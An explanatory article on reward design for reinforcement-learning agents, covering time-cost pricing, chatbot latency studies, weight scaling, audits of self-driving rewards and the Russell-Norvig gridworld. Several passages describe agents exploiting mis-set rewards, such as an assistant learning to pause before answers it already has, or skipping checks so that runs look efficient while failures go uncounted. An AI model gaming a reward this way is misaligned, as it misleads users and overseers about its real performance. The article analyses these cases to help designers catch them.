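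Niv and colleagues also proposed that the steady background level of dopamine in the brain encodes R. *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) tested this on healthy volunteers and found, contrary to the proposal, that dopamine's effect on vigor did not depend on opportunity cost. *Computational Modeling of Parkinson's Disease Across Scales*, a review, describes patients as behaving as if they underestimated the opportunity cost of time, and so moving slowly even when moving faster would bring more reward. The opportunity cost calculation is valid whether or not dopamine encodes R.

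The designer also has to add a penalty for the developer's waiting. Suppose the penalty is 0.3 points per minute and the gap between jobs is 10 minutes. After subtracting her waiting, asking earns 6.9 points every 12 minutes, or 0.575 per minute, which is again the highest rate. A minute is then worth 0.3 + 0.575 = 0.875 points in total. If only her waiting counted, the thorough repair would be the better choice, but including the queue behind her makes asking better. The 0.575 should be charged only to an agent trained on one job at a time, because an agent trained to maximise its long-run rate already accounts for the queue and would otherwise count it twice.

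### What people's time is worth

Governments have had to price people's time for decades, because faster journeys are among the main benefits of a new road or railway. The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) publishes values for its grant applicants. USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) uses $21.80 per person-hour, in 2024 prices. In its worked example, a railway crossing delays 1,000 cars a day by an average of two minutes, with 1.52 people in each car. Removing the delay saves about 18,500 person-hours a year, worth $403,155.

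Federal guidance values an hour of waiting at $43.60, twice as much as an hour of travelling, according to Caltrans (2026), California's transport department. In older guidance, USDOT used the same ratio, valuing personal time on local journeys at 50% of earnings and time spent waiting or changing between services at 100%. It also valued business travel at 100% of earnings, because the employer pays for the hour.

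The designer also needs a price for the fix to convert dollars into points. If the developer would pay $10 for it, one point is worth $1 and an interruption costs her $2. At $21.80 an hour, a minute costs 36 cents, so c is 0.36 and the assistant should do the thorough repair. At the waiting rate, c is 0.73 and it should ask first.

The assistant's behaviour therefore depends more on whether the developer is waiting or has other work to do than on the exact dollar figure. Caltrans values the time of people on public transport at $16.45 per hour, about a quarter below the federal value. Doubling the Caltrans figure for waiting gives a c of 0.55, and asking is still the best choice.

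Official values also change over time. British values of travel time come from a national study of 2014 and 2015, according to the Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change*, a notice of updates to its data. For future years, the department raises the value per person by 1.5% a year in real terms. After ten years the value is 16% higher, so if a designer copies the figure into a reward and never updates it, the delay penalty will gradually become too low. That would affect the choice with a c of 0.45 but not with a c of 0.36.

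The British data book also lists values by income band. If a designer used those, a shared assistant would learn to keep poorer users waiting so that it could serve richer ones sooner. A single value for everyone avoids this but ignores differences in what people would pay.

### When people seem to like slow replies

People may feel differently about waiting for software than about waiting for a bus. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) found that slower chatbot replies got better ratings. They gave 240 people writing and advice tasks to do with a chatbot, and delayed the first word of every reply by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The text then appeared at the same speed for everyone.

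On a seven-point scale, people rated the replies 5.76 for thoughtfulness after 2-second delays, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also found the replies more useful at 9 seconds than at 2. The same model wrote the replies in every group. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the system was thinking. The delay had no detectable effect on how many prompts people sent or how often they copied the output, but participants were paid to finish set tasks, so they had little opportunity to leave.

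Conversation with a virtual character gave the opposite result. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), longer delays made the characters seem less competent and made people less willing to talk to them again. Of 54 participants, 57% preferred the character that answered after 1.5 seconds, and 61% disliked the one that took 6.5 seconds. People probably expect faster replies in speech than in writing.

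*Worth the Wait* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) draws on evidence from ordinary use of compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. To save money, the site sometimes reused a stored answer when a question came up again, which made the whole text appear almost at once. A random draw decided whether a visitor saw a stored answer or watched the model write a new one.

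Visitors liked the same answers less when they arrived instantly. Across 265 texts shown both ways, a text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Visitors also called the instant versions superficial and incorrect more often.

A second comparison suggests that people do not value slowness. Chen and colleagues looked at 324,029 conversations in which both answers appeared gradually, and used days when a model's provider was congested to separate the effect of delay from the effect of a harder question. Slower answers were no more likely to win, but they did make visitors less likely to ask another question. Doubling the wait lowered that chance by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23.1%.

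Most of that loss came from the longest waits. Chen and colleagues sorted the conversations into tenths by how slow the answers were for their length. Among the fastest 80%, where typical waits ran from 10 to 40 seconds, speed made almost no difference. In the next tenth, where the typical wait was 55 seconds, follow-up questions were 0.9 points less common than in the fastest tenth. In the slowest tenth, where the typical wait was 111 seconds, they were 3.6 points less common.

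The studies would give a designer quite different weights for delay. Walker and colleagues' method derives the weights from satisfaction ratings. Applied to the ratings that Tan and colleagues collected, it would reward delay for the first few seconds, and an agent trained on it would learn to pause before giving an answer it already had. Votes between two chatbots would give a delay penalty near zero, partly because a delay that slows both answers can't favour either one.

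Follow-up questions are a better guide here, because a visitor who has waited too long can leave. They suggest a delay penalty that starts only after about 40 seconds, rather than a flat penalty per second. The 40 seconds applies to people chatting with a website, though. A developer who has handed over a repair expects to wait for minutes, and may care more about whether she can predict how many.

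### Compromises that no charge can reach

Even a designer who knows the users' preferences well may find that no value of c produces the behaviour they want. Raise the discomfort charge in the four-option example to 3, so that asking is worth 6.5 points before the time charge. The options worth considering are then:

- the quick try, worth 6 points in 1 minute
- asking first, worth 6.5 points in 2 minutes
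- the thorough repair, worth 9 points in 5 minutes

None of these options beats another on both value and time, so each is a reasonable compromise for somebody. A developer with three minutes to spare would choose asking, but an agent that maximises value minus c × minutes never will, whatever c is. The thorough repair has the highest return when c is below 0.75, and the quick try does when c is above it. At 0.75 those two tie at 5.25, and asking returns 5.

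A graph of value against minutes shows why. A straight line from the quick try to the thorough repair passes through 6.75 at two minutes. Asking falls below that line, in a dent in the frontier of achievable results. Changing c only changes the slope of the line the agent uses to compare options, and a straight line of any slope touches one of the outer points before it reaches a point inside the dent.

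An agent could fill the dent by choosing at random. If it makes the quick try three times out of four and does the thorough repair otherwise, it averages 2 minutes and 6.75 points, which is better than asking every time. That may be a good solution over thousands of repairs, but a developer with three minutes to spare has a one-in-four chance of waiting for five.

Making the time charge quadratic helps. With a charge of 0.14 × minutes², the quick try returns 5.86, asking returns 5.94 and the thorough repair returns 5.5, so the agent asks. Any multiplier between about 0.12 and 0.17 has the same effect. The designer could also keep the linear charge and set a limit of three minutes, as in the constrained methods discussed under corrections.

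Lowering the discomfort penalty back to 2 would also make the agent ask, but the reward would then understate how much interruptions bother people. The agent would interrupt them even when they would rather wait.

### Scale and frequency

A term's real weight depends on its units, how large the term gets, and how often it applies. If the program applies a penalty of 0.3 every second instead of every minute, the penalty becomes 18 per minute, and the assistant gives up on every repair.

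Bonuses can be mis-set in the same way. Suppose a working fix passes all five of the code's tests and a failed fix passes none, and the program adds 10 points for each test instead of 10 for the whole repair. A working fix is now worth 50 points, so the 2-point charge for an interruption matters little, and asking becomes the best option for any c up to 15.5. A designer who notices that the assistant asks too many questions may raise the discomfort charge instead of correcting the bonus.

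Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, met both problems when they trained a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. Their reward had this form at each step:

reward = bonus weight × success − distance weight × distance − effort weight × effort

The distance term measures how far the fingertip is from its target. It also penalises delay, because it keeps adding up until the finger arrives. The effort term covers things like large muscle signals and jerky movement, so it corresponds to discomfort.

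In one task the arm had four seconds to press a button of the right colour, and it earned the bonus once per press. The baseline weights were 8 for the bonus and 1 for distance. The distance charge applied at every step, and under the main formula it could never exceed 0.1 per step. At 20 steps per second, the rate at which Selder and colleagues sampled the fingertip in another task, a four-second trial has 80 steps, so the distance charges could total 8, about the same as the bonus despite the eight-to-one weights.

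In the other task, the fingertip had to follow a moving ball for ten seconds, and the arm earned the bonus at every step it spent inside the ball, up to 200 times at 20 steps per second. A bonus weight of 0.125 could therefore earn 25 points in total, about three times as much as a single bonus with a weight of 8. Lower weights therefore worked better here. Values from 0.125 to 1 gave good tracking, while 8, which had worked well for the buttons, made it worse.

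### How exact the weights have to be

Selder and colleagues trained more than 500 policies to see how much the weights could vary before the arm failed. In the button task without an effort term, a wide range of weights worked. Bonus weights of 0.5, 8, 50 and 100 all gave a 100% success rate, while with 0 or 0.25 the arm usually approached the button but didn't press it. Distance weights made little difference from 0.1 to 10, which is a hundredfold range, although Selder and colleagues describe it as three orders of magnitude in their discussion.

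The step-shaped loss would produce this pattern. A finger that hovers beside the right button incurs almost no distance penalty. Pressing the button earns the bonus but also starts the next trial, usually with a target further away, so the penalties begin again. If reaching the next button adds about 0.4 in distance penalties (an illustrative figure), a bonus of 0.25 is too small to offset them, but a bonus of 0.5 is enough. Once the bonus makes pressing worthwhile, making it two hundred times larger doesn't change what the arm should do.

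The size of the bonus can also change how long the arm takes to learn. Training needed 12 million steps to settle with a bonus of 8, 17 million with 50 and 24 million with 100. The step calculation leaves this out because it assumes the agent has already found its best option.

Adding the effort term narrowed the range. Effort weights of 2 or more tended to reduce the success rate, depending on the formula for effort. With weights above 10, three of the four formulas left the arm unable to do the task, and in some cases it barely moved. This is the same failure as giving up when c is above 6, because doing nothing becomes the best policy once acting is penalized heavily enough. Selder and colleagues therefore advise designers to start with distance and a bonus, and add effort only if the movement is unstable.

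They tried this advice on two further tasks. A simulated hand learned to type with an error rate of at most 10%, using a bonus with a weight of 30 that it earned once per key. An arm learned to park a toy car by remote control and succeeded in every test run, using a bonus with a weight of 1 that it could earn at every step. The results are encouraging, but all five tasks have a clear definition of success, and none lets the agent end a run early by failing, which would give it more ways to respond to a bad weight.

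Other researchers, including some who train traffic signals, have found behaviour much more sensitive to the weights. Both findings can be right, because sensitivity depends on how close the weights are to a boundary. In the four-option example, a researcher who tried charges of 2, 3, 4 and 5 would see the same behaviour every time and report that the weight hardly matters. One who tried 0.4 and 0.6 would see the assistant go from never asking questions to always asking them. A task with many similar options, such as slightly different timings for a traffic light, has many boundaries close together, so even a small change in a weight is likely to cross one.

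The success rate can also overstate the harm from a mis-set weight, because near the boundary where the agent's behaviour switches, its two options can be nearly equal in value. Suppose the true charge is 5.9 and the designer trains with 6.1. The success rate falls from 60% to zero, but at the true charge the quick try was worth only 0.1 points, so users lose almost nothing by their own standards.

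When the agent can choose any duration, as the simulated rat can, the total penalty for effort and time rises smoothly with the error in the charge rather than in steps, and slowly at first. A charge that is too high or too low by a factor of two raises the total by 6%, and an error of a factor of four raises it by 25%.

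## Checking a reward before training

A designer can catch many bad weights with arithmetic before training. A return is a sum of rewards, so the designer can calculate the score of any run they can describe and look for bad runs that outscore good ones.

### Five outcomes on paper

In the billing-page example, a working repair adds 50 points, each minute subtracts 1, and the run stops after two hours. A reviewer first lists ways the run could end, including failures and runs in which the agent does almost nothing. The developer ranks them by preference before seeing any points, and the reviewer then calculates the returns.

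| Outcome | Developer's rank | Return, original weights | Return, revised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working repair after 30 minutes | 1 | 20 | 120 |
| Working repair after 90 minutes | 2 | −40 | 60 |
| Gives up after 5 minutes | 3 | −5 | −5 |
| Runs out of time at 120 minutes | 4 | −120 | −120 |
| Hands over a broken repair after 10 minutes | 5 | −10 | −210 |

The developer ranks the broken repair last because it could charge customers twice before anyone notices. But under the original weights, the broken repair scores 30 points more than a working repair that takes 90 minutes, and giving up scores higher than either. The revised weights make a working repair worth 150 points and a broken one −200, so all five returns now match her ranking.

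Many other weights would produce the same order, so the reviewer also needs to know how much of one thing the agent will trade for another. This rate of exchange is the indifference point, at which two options have equal returns. Under the revised weights, a broken repair scores 350 points less than a working one that takes the same time, so one failure counts the same as 350 minutes saved. The agent will run a 10-minute final test only if it lowers the chance of a broken repair by more than 10/350, or about 3 percentage points. Under the original weights, the reduction would have to be 20 percentage points. Most developers could say whether they would wait ten minutes to cut the risk by 3 percentage points.

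The reviewer can also compare a safe option with a gamble. If B is the safe option, C is winning the gamble and A is losing it, the chance of winning, p, that makes them equal satisfies

return of B = p × return of C + (1 − p) × return of A

Giving up at once returns 0. A half-hour attempt returns 120 if it works and −230 if it leaves the page broken, so the break-even probability of success, p, is 230/350, or about 66%. If the developer wants the agent to attempt only repairs with at least a 90% chance of working, the penalty for a broken repair should be 1,050 points instead of 200.

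### A crash, a parked car and a successful trip

Knox and colleagues applied these comparisons to published rewards for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers and studied 10 of them closely, writing to the researchers for details that the papers left out. For each reward, they estimated the return of a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. They assumed that everyone involved would prefer a parked car to a certain crash.

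The calculation was possible for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where ordinary road safety doesn't apply. Usually, the car had collected enough points for speed or distance before the crash to outweigh the penalty. For example, *CARLA* (2017), which introduced a widely used driving simulator, gave 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points for total collision damage. The penalty for wrecking the car therefore equalled the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. With 3 points for speeding up and a 2-point penalty for leaving the lane, a crash halfway through a one-kilometre trip returned 501, compared with 0 for staying parked.

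The two remaining rewards ranked the three drives correctly, so only their indifference points could reveal a problem. One came from Isele, Rahimi and colleagues' *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). It subtracted 0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds, subtracted 10 for a crash and added 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed a 20-metre crossing that takes 4 seconds, and a 20-second time limit:

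- crossing successfully: 20 steps × −0.01 + 1 = 0.8
- crashing halfway: 10 steps × −0.01 − 10 = −10.1
- staying parked: 100 steps × −0.01 = −1

The indifference point is (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1), or 83.5%. A car that crashed once for every five successful crossings, or once every 110 metres, would score about the same as one that never moved.

The same numbers make one crash equivalent to 218 extra seconds, because each second subtracts 0.05 points and a crash scores 10.9 points less than a success. A driving style that saves one second per crossing therefore raises the average return if it causes fewer than about one extra crash per 220 crossings.

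The time limit also affects the indifference point. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds when something blocked the car's view. If the other figures stay the same, a parked car then returns −3, and the indifference point falls to 65%, or fewer than two successes per crash. The agent has more reason to risk a crash because the total penalty for waiting has grown while the crash penalty has stayed the same.

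The most cautious of the nine rewards came from *LeTS-Drive* (2019), a paper on driving through crowds. Its indifference point was about one crash per kilometre. (The appendix misprints the return for the crash, but the final figure follows from the published formula.) Knox and colleagues estimated that even drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers crash about 2,000 times less often than this. Isele and colleagues would have to raise their crash penalty from 10 to roughly 180,000 to match those drivers' crash rate.

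One practical argument for small crash penalties is that an untrained car crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the car improves. A penalty set to suit a poor driver is a training aid rather than a measure of how bad a crash is, because it has to change whenever the driver gets better.

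They also suggest expressing every term in money, which removes the need for separate weights. USDOT valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. Its more recent value for travel time is $21.80 per person-hour, so preventing one death is worth about as much as saving 530,000 hours of travel.

### The full list of checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four in the table is faulty, and failing any of the others is a warning sign.

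| Check | What the reviewer looks for | Result for driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards that hint at how to behave, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping; of the 8 studied closely, none offered a guarantee |
| Order of preference | A worse run with a higher return | 7 of 9 failed |
| Indifference points | A rate of failure that people would not accept | 9 of 9 failed |
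| Learnable loopholes | A bad habit that raises a trained agent's return | No catastrophic cases, one mild one |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but have no term | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Weights tuned until the agent behaved well | 8 of 8 whose designers described their process |
| Incomplete description | No statement of the reward, discount factor, step length or ending conditions | 9 of 10 failed |

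Shaping adds hints about good behaviour to the rewards that measure outcomes. A penalty for lane changes, for example, would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. In one safe form of shaping, the designer scores each situation for how promising it looks and gives the agent the change in that score at every step. Over an endless run, these extra points add up to an amount fixed by the starting situation. Knox and colleagues did not count the step penalties in *LeTS-Drive* or in Isele's reward as shaping, presumably because passengers care about time in its own right.

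Reviewers can do the loophole check only after an agent has been trained. The reviewer takes a run that shows an unwanted behaviour, imagines the same run without it, and compares the returns. In the mild case from the audit, a racing car stayed in the middle of the track when a faster line was available, because its reward penalised distance from the centre.

Redundant terms can make the total penalty for an event too large even when each weight looks sensible. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair bills, the agent loses points twice for the same crash. A reviewer who checks each weight alone will miss this, but the total return for a run with a crash will include both penalties.

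Comparing runs can also expose a faulty measurement, as it did with the assistant's quick first reply. Suppose a reward gives points for the fraction of the route covered. A taxi that always stops halfway then has the same average return as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, though Knox and colleagues would much rather use the one that cancels.

Their audit first appeared in 2021, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published it in 2023. There is little sign that checking methods improved soon afterwards. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from these eight manual checks, and judged driving too complex for a manual search for unintended incentives to be practical. That is a fair objection to searching for every loophole, but comparing three simple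 drives takes only a few lines of arithmetic. The review recommends software that generates dangerous scenarios as a starting point for automatic checks. This evidence is about checking methods, so it doesn't show whether researchers now set better crash penalties.

### How experts choose the numbers

Trial and error is also common outside driving. Booth, Knox and colleagues (*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 22 had used trial and error to refine their latest reward. Eighteen had judged their rewards by watching an agent after training, and only two had scored example runs.

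Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour to design a reward for a small grid world. Most were graduate students, and all had researched or used reinforcement learning or taken a course that covered it in depth. Food is in one corner of the grid and water in another. The agent's goal is to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible, but it can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The reward is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty.

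Sixteen people, or 53%, submitted rewards that did not encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout of food and water, even a perfect learner would have eaten less than it could. Booth and colleagues attribute this mainly to how people chose the numbers. In 83% of sessions, participants scored each situation by how good it looked on its own. But the agent adds up the scores over time, so a mildly good situation that it can stay in may earn a higher total than a very good one that takes effort to reach.

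One participant set the reward at 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. This ranking seems reasonable, but if the food is nine steps from the water, the best policy is to stand at the water and never eat. On a fairly lucky trip, the agent walks to the food without getting thirsty (9 × 0.3 = 2.7), eats for ten steps (10) and walks back hungry and thirsty (−9), for a total of 3.7 in 28 steps. Drinking at the water for 28 steps earns about 5, even if the agent is thirsty for one step in eleven.

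Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate or that the agent might visit some situations more often than others. Calculating the return of whole runs would have exposed the problem, because the run spent drinking has the higher return.

Booth and colleagues also found that people overfitted their rewards, choosing numbers that suited one learning algorithm or its settings and worked worse with others. The researchers retrained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a participant as overfitting if a reward the participant had discarded beat the final choice by a set margin under at least one algorithm. Of the 30 participants, 22 had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, and 15 of those 22 (68%) overfitted by this measure.

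The margin was also small, averaging four more fed steps per 200-step episode, and a discarded reward had several chances to score higher. When Booth and colleagues averaged performance across the three algorithms instead, the figure fell to 46%. But some cases were extreme. One participant dropped a reward that averaged about 28 fed steps per episode with one of the algorithms for one that averaged 0.2.

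### Checking the discount factor with the weights

In a larger experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for the same game. They ranked the rewards by how much the agents ate during training, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.07, so a reward's position in one ranking barely predicted its position in the other.

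One reward function gave agents 0.1 for being fed and not thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 training runs at each setting, agents averaged somewhere between 2 and 10 fed steps per episode with a discount factor of 0.99, and between 43 and 51 with a discount factor of 0.8. Part of the difference may come from changes in how quickly agents learned, since the totals included early episodes.

The discount factor also changes the exchange rates before any learning begins. The table shows the three drives from the intersection reward again, with the discount applied at each 0.2-second step.

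| Discount factor | Crash halfway | Parked | Success | Successes per crash at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.99 | −9.14 | −0.63 | 0.64 | 7 |
| 0.8 | −1.12 | −0.050 | −0.038 | 88 |

With a factor of 0.8, the car seems far more careful because the reward for arriving is four seconds away and counts for almost nothing. A successful crossing scores only 0.012 more than staying parked. A reviewer who saw only the weights (−0.01, −10 and 1) could not tell whether the car would be reckless or have hardly any reason to move.

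Knox and colleagues leave discounting out of their calculations because they regard it as a tool for learning, not part of the task. Booth and colleagues advise designers to define the reward and discount factor twice, once to state the real problem and once to help the algorithm learn. A reviewer can follow both by calculating returns first without a discount to see whether the weights match what people want, and then with the training discount to see what the agent will pursue.

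### Scoring the agreement

When the list of runs is long, a single score helps a designer compare several sets of weights. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the trajectory alignment coefficient, where a trajectory is the record of one run. A person says which run in each pair is better, and a program checks whether the returns put the pair in the same order. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

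coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The five outcomes for the billing page make ten pairs. The original weights agree with the developer on seven and disagree on three, so the coefficient is (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4. The revised weights give a coefficient of 1. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant leaves the coefficient unchanged, as it should.

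The coefficient treats all disagreements as equally serious. In one of Muslimani and colleagues' examples, a successful drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A policy that crashes on 10% of trips averages 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, although most people would prefer to stay parked. The reward ranks the other five pairs correctly, which gives a coefficient of 0.67. With a hundred pairs and the same single mistake, the coefficient would be 0.98, but the reward would still favour the policy that crashes. A reviewer therefore needs to read the pairs on which the reward and people's preferences disagree, as well as the coefficient.

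Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient by asking 11 practitioners to choose the better of two rewards for the food-and-water game. Participants chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards and a ranked set of 12 runs, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw a chart of the disagreements as well. They also rated the work as less demanding. However, the ranking came from the game's own measure of success, not from a person, and in most pairs one of the rewards produced agents that hardly ate. Choosing between two nearly adequate rewards would probably be harder.

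In a later experiment with a more realistic task, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to tune eight weights for a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad. Everyone could see the returns of paired runs and which run an expert preferred, but only six people saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the six people's final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. With groups this small, one or two people can change the result a great deal. For example, one perfect reward and four complete failures would produce the 20%.

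Tuning was still slow. Participants changed the weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it, so the researchers developed a method that learns a reward directly from the comparisons.

### Outcomes that nobody listed

All these checks depend on which runs are on the list. In the food-and-water game, 25 of the 30 submitted rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners. A reviewer who took every example from the adjacent-corner layout would have approved at least 11 rewards that fail in the opposite-corner layout.

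Muslimani and colleagues warn that runs from one part of a task can miss faults elsewhere. Adding more runs of the same kind doesn't solve this. They found that scores from 12 runs already had a correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200. They recommend using different kinds of runs, and produced theirs by partly training agents on different rewards. Even a varied set can miss behaviour that only a stronger agent would discover.

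A reward may have no term for an outcome that matters. The spacecraft study assumed that its eight quantities were enough to describe a good landing. If a driving reward measures progress but not comfort, a jerky ride and a smooth one can have the same return, and nobody will notice unless someone compares them. The coding assistant's revised weights score a perfect 1 on the developer's five outcomes, but none of those outcomes involves her colleagues waiting for the test machine. Asking the colleagues to add bad outcomes to the list would reveal this omission before training starts.

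## When the time penalty is too large or too small: quitting, rushing and stalling

A small grid world in Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* shows how much an agent's behaviour can depend on the size of a time penalty. The grid is simple enough to solve exactly, and changing one number in its reward makes the agent quit, rush, take care or stay in the grid for ever.

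### One number on a small grid

The grid in the chapter *Making Complex Decisions* is four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. The top right corner is a good exit worth 1 point, and the square below it is a bad exit worth −1. A wall fills one square in the middle. Each move goes the intended way 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time, and an agent that hits a wall stays where it is. Every square except the exits gives the same step reward, and rewards are not discounted.

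The choice is starkest two squares to the right of the start. From there, a short cut reaches the good exit in three moves but passes beside the bad exit. The long way goes back through the start and around the wall, and takes seven moves if the agent doesn't slip.

The table gives the thresholds from the textbook's third edition; they differ in other editions. The last two columns follow from the grid's rules, assuming the agent starts on that square.

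| Step reward | What the agent does | Chance of the bad exit | Average moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Heads for the nearest exit, even the bad one | 98.9% | 2.5 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Takes the short cut | 13.5% | 3.8 |
| −0.04 | Goes the long way round | 2.6% | 8.4 |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Goes the long way and never risks a slip into the bad exit | 0% | 10.3 |
| Above 0 | Avoids both exits | 0% | Never ends |

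Other policies are best in the gaps between these ranges. The decision in the third row is close. Chen calculates in the lecture slides *Markov Decision Processes* that, at a step reward of −0.04, the long way is worth 0.611 and the short cut 0.592.

In the fourth row, the agent's caution leads to odd-looking behaviour in the square beside the bad exit. The agent keeps walking into the wall opposite the exit until a slip carries it up or down, which takes five moves on average. The penalty per move is so small at this setting that the agent will make any number of moves to remove the last bit of risk.

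Solving the grid directly confirms the boundaries at −0.0850, −0.0221 and 0, but puts the other two at about −1.650 and −0.453. It also settles a disagreement between two sets of teaching materials about what an agent beside the bad exit should do when the step reward is below −1.6284. In Chen's slides the agent goes straight into the bad exit, while in Gao (2021), *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, it moves up towards the good one. Gao's arrow is right only down to about −1.650, and Chen's is right below that. Hahsler's *MDP*, a coded version of the grid, applies the penalty to moves instead of squares. Every square is then worth 0.04 more, because the final move into an exit carries no penalty. The best policy stays the same.

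The thresholds scale with the exit rewards. If the exits were worth 50 and −50, the agent would start heading straight for the bad one at a step reward of about −82.

An agent in the corner below the bad exit can step up into that exit or walk back to the left. Stepping up is better once the square on the left is worth less than −1. With a step reward of −0.5, that square is worth about −1.17, so the agent loses fewer points by failing quickly than by taking the long walk to the good exit.

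### When quitting pays

The same comparison works for any task with a step penalty. Let p be the chance that the agent succeeds if it continues, G the value of success, F the charge for failing or quitting, c the step penalty, and n the number of steps it expects to take. The average returns are:

continuing = p × G − (1 − p) × F − c × n

quitting now = −F

Adding F to both sides shows that continuing pays only if

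p × (G + F) > c × n

Suppose success is worth 10 points, each step subtracts 0.1, and a job takes 300 steps with an even chance of success. The steps subtract 30 points in total, so with no penalty for failing or quitting, continuing returns −25 on average and quitting at the start returns 0. If failing and quitting each carry a penalty of F points, continuing is better only when 0.5 × (10 + F) exceeds 30, so F must be more than 50.

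Before adding a quitting penalty of 50, the designer should check the other weights. Even an agent certain to succeed would lose 30 points to step penalties on a job worth 10. If those weights are right, the job isn't worth the time and the agent is right to quit. A large F would force it to finish anyway. If the step penalty is ten times too high, lowering it to 0.01 is the better fix. The step penalties then total 3 points and half the value of success is 5, so the agent continues without a quitting penalty.

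The formula also assumes that quitting and failing carry the same charge. Designers often leave quitting free and penalise only failure, and then a bigger failure penalty makes quitting more attractive. If Q is a separate charge for quitting, the condition becomes

p × G − (1 − p) × F + Q > c × n

In the example, raising F from 50 to 100 means Q has to rise from 50 to 75 just to keep the agent at the break-even point. This matters for the coding assistant because the developer would much rather it gave up than handed over a broken repair. She needs two different penalties, and the right size for each depends on the other.

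Rushing comes from the same trade-off on a smaller scale, as with the 10-minute final test in the billing-page example. With G at 10 and F at 50, an agent with a step penalty of 0.4 will skip 20 steps of checking that would raise its chance of success by 10 percentage points. Its runs will look efficient if nobody counts the failures.

### Learning to quit before learning to succeed

An untrained agent almost never succeeds, so p is close to zero. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, F must be more than 290 if the chance of success is 10%, and more than 2,990 if it is 1%. The final, skilled agent might do well with an F of 60, but the beginner gets a better return from quitting.

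The habit of quitting can become permanent. Quitting takes one action, so the agent can discover it by accident within a few runs, while success may take hundreds of correct steps in a row. Once the agent quits most of the time, it gets little practice at the later steps, and p stays low. The agent may therefore fail to learn to complete jobs even when completing one earns more reward than quitting. It helps to start from a policy that already has some skill, or to start with a small step penalty and raise it, much as Knox and colleagues suggest for crash penalties.

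Time already spent doesn't affect the comparison, because n counts only the steps still to come. Suppose F is 30. At the start of the 300-step job, continuing is worth 0.5 × 40 = 20 but incurs a time penalty of 30, so the agent quits. With 200 steps left the two are equal, and after that the agent should continue, provided its chance of success hasn't fallen. Quitting caused by a large time penalty should therefore cluster at the start of runs. An agent that quits mostly near the end has probably learned something discouraging about the job.

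A step penalty can also stop a learning method from working. *CS 4804 Homework 8 Solution Sketches*, a set of university course answers, gives an example with two states, one with twice the step penalty of the other. One action moves the agent between the states, and the other has a 10% chance of ending the run. If the first policy only moves back and forth, the run never ends and its return is minus infinity. Policy iteration, which improves a policy by comparing the returns of different actions, assumes that the agent will go back to the old policy after trying an alternative. Every alternative therefore also has a return of minus infinity, and the method makes no progress. A discount factor fixes this by keeping the returns finite.

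Penalties on something other than time can have the same effect. In *Solving the Order Batching and Sequencing Problem using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cals, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to decide how a simulated warehouse should pick customers' orders. The agent lost 0.0075 points for each late order and 0.005 for each infeasible action, such as choosing an order when nobody was free to pick it. At the end, it received the square of the fraction of orders shipped on time, so at most 1 point.

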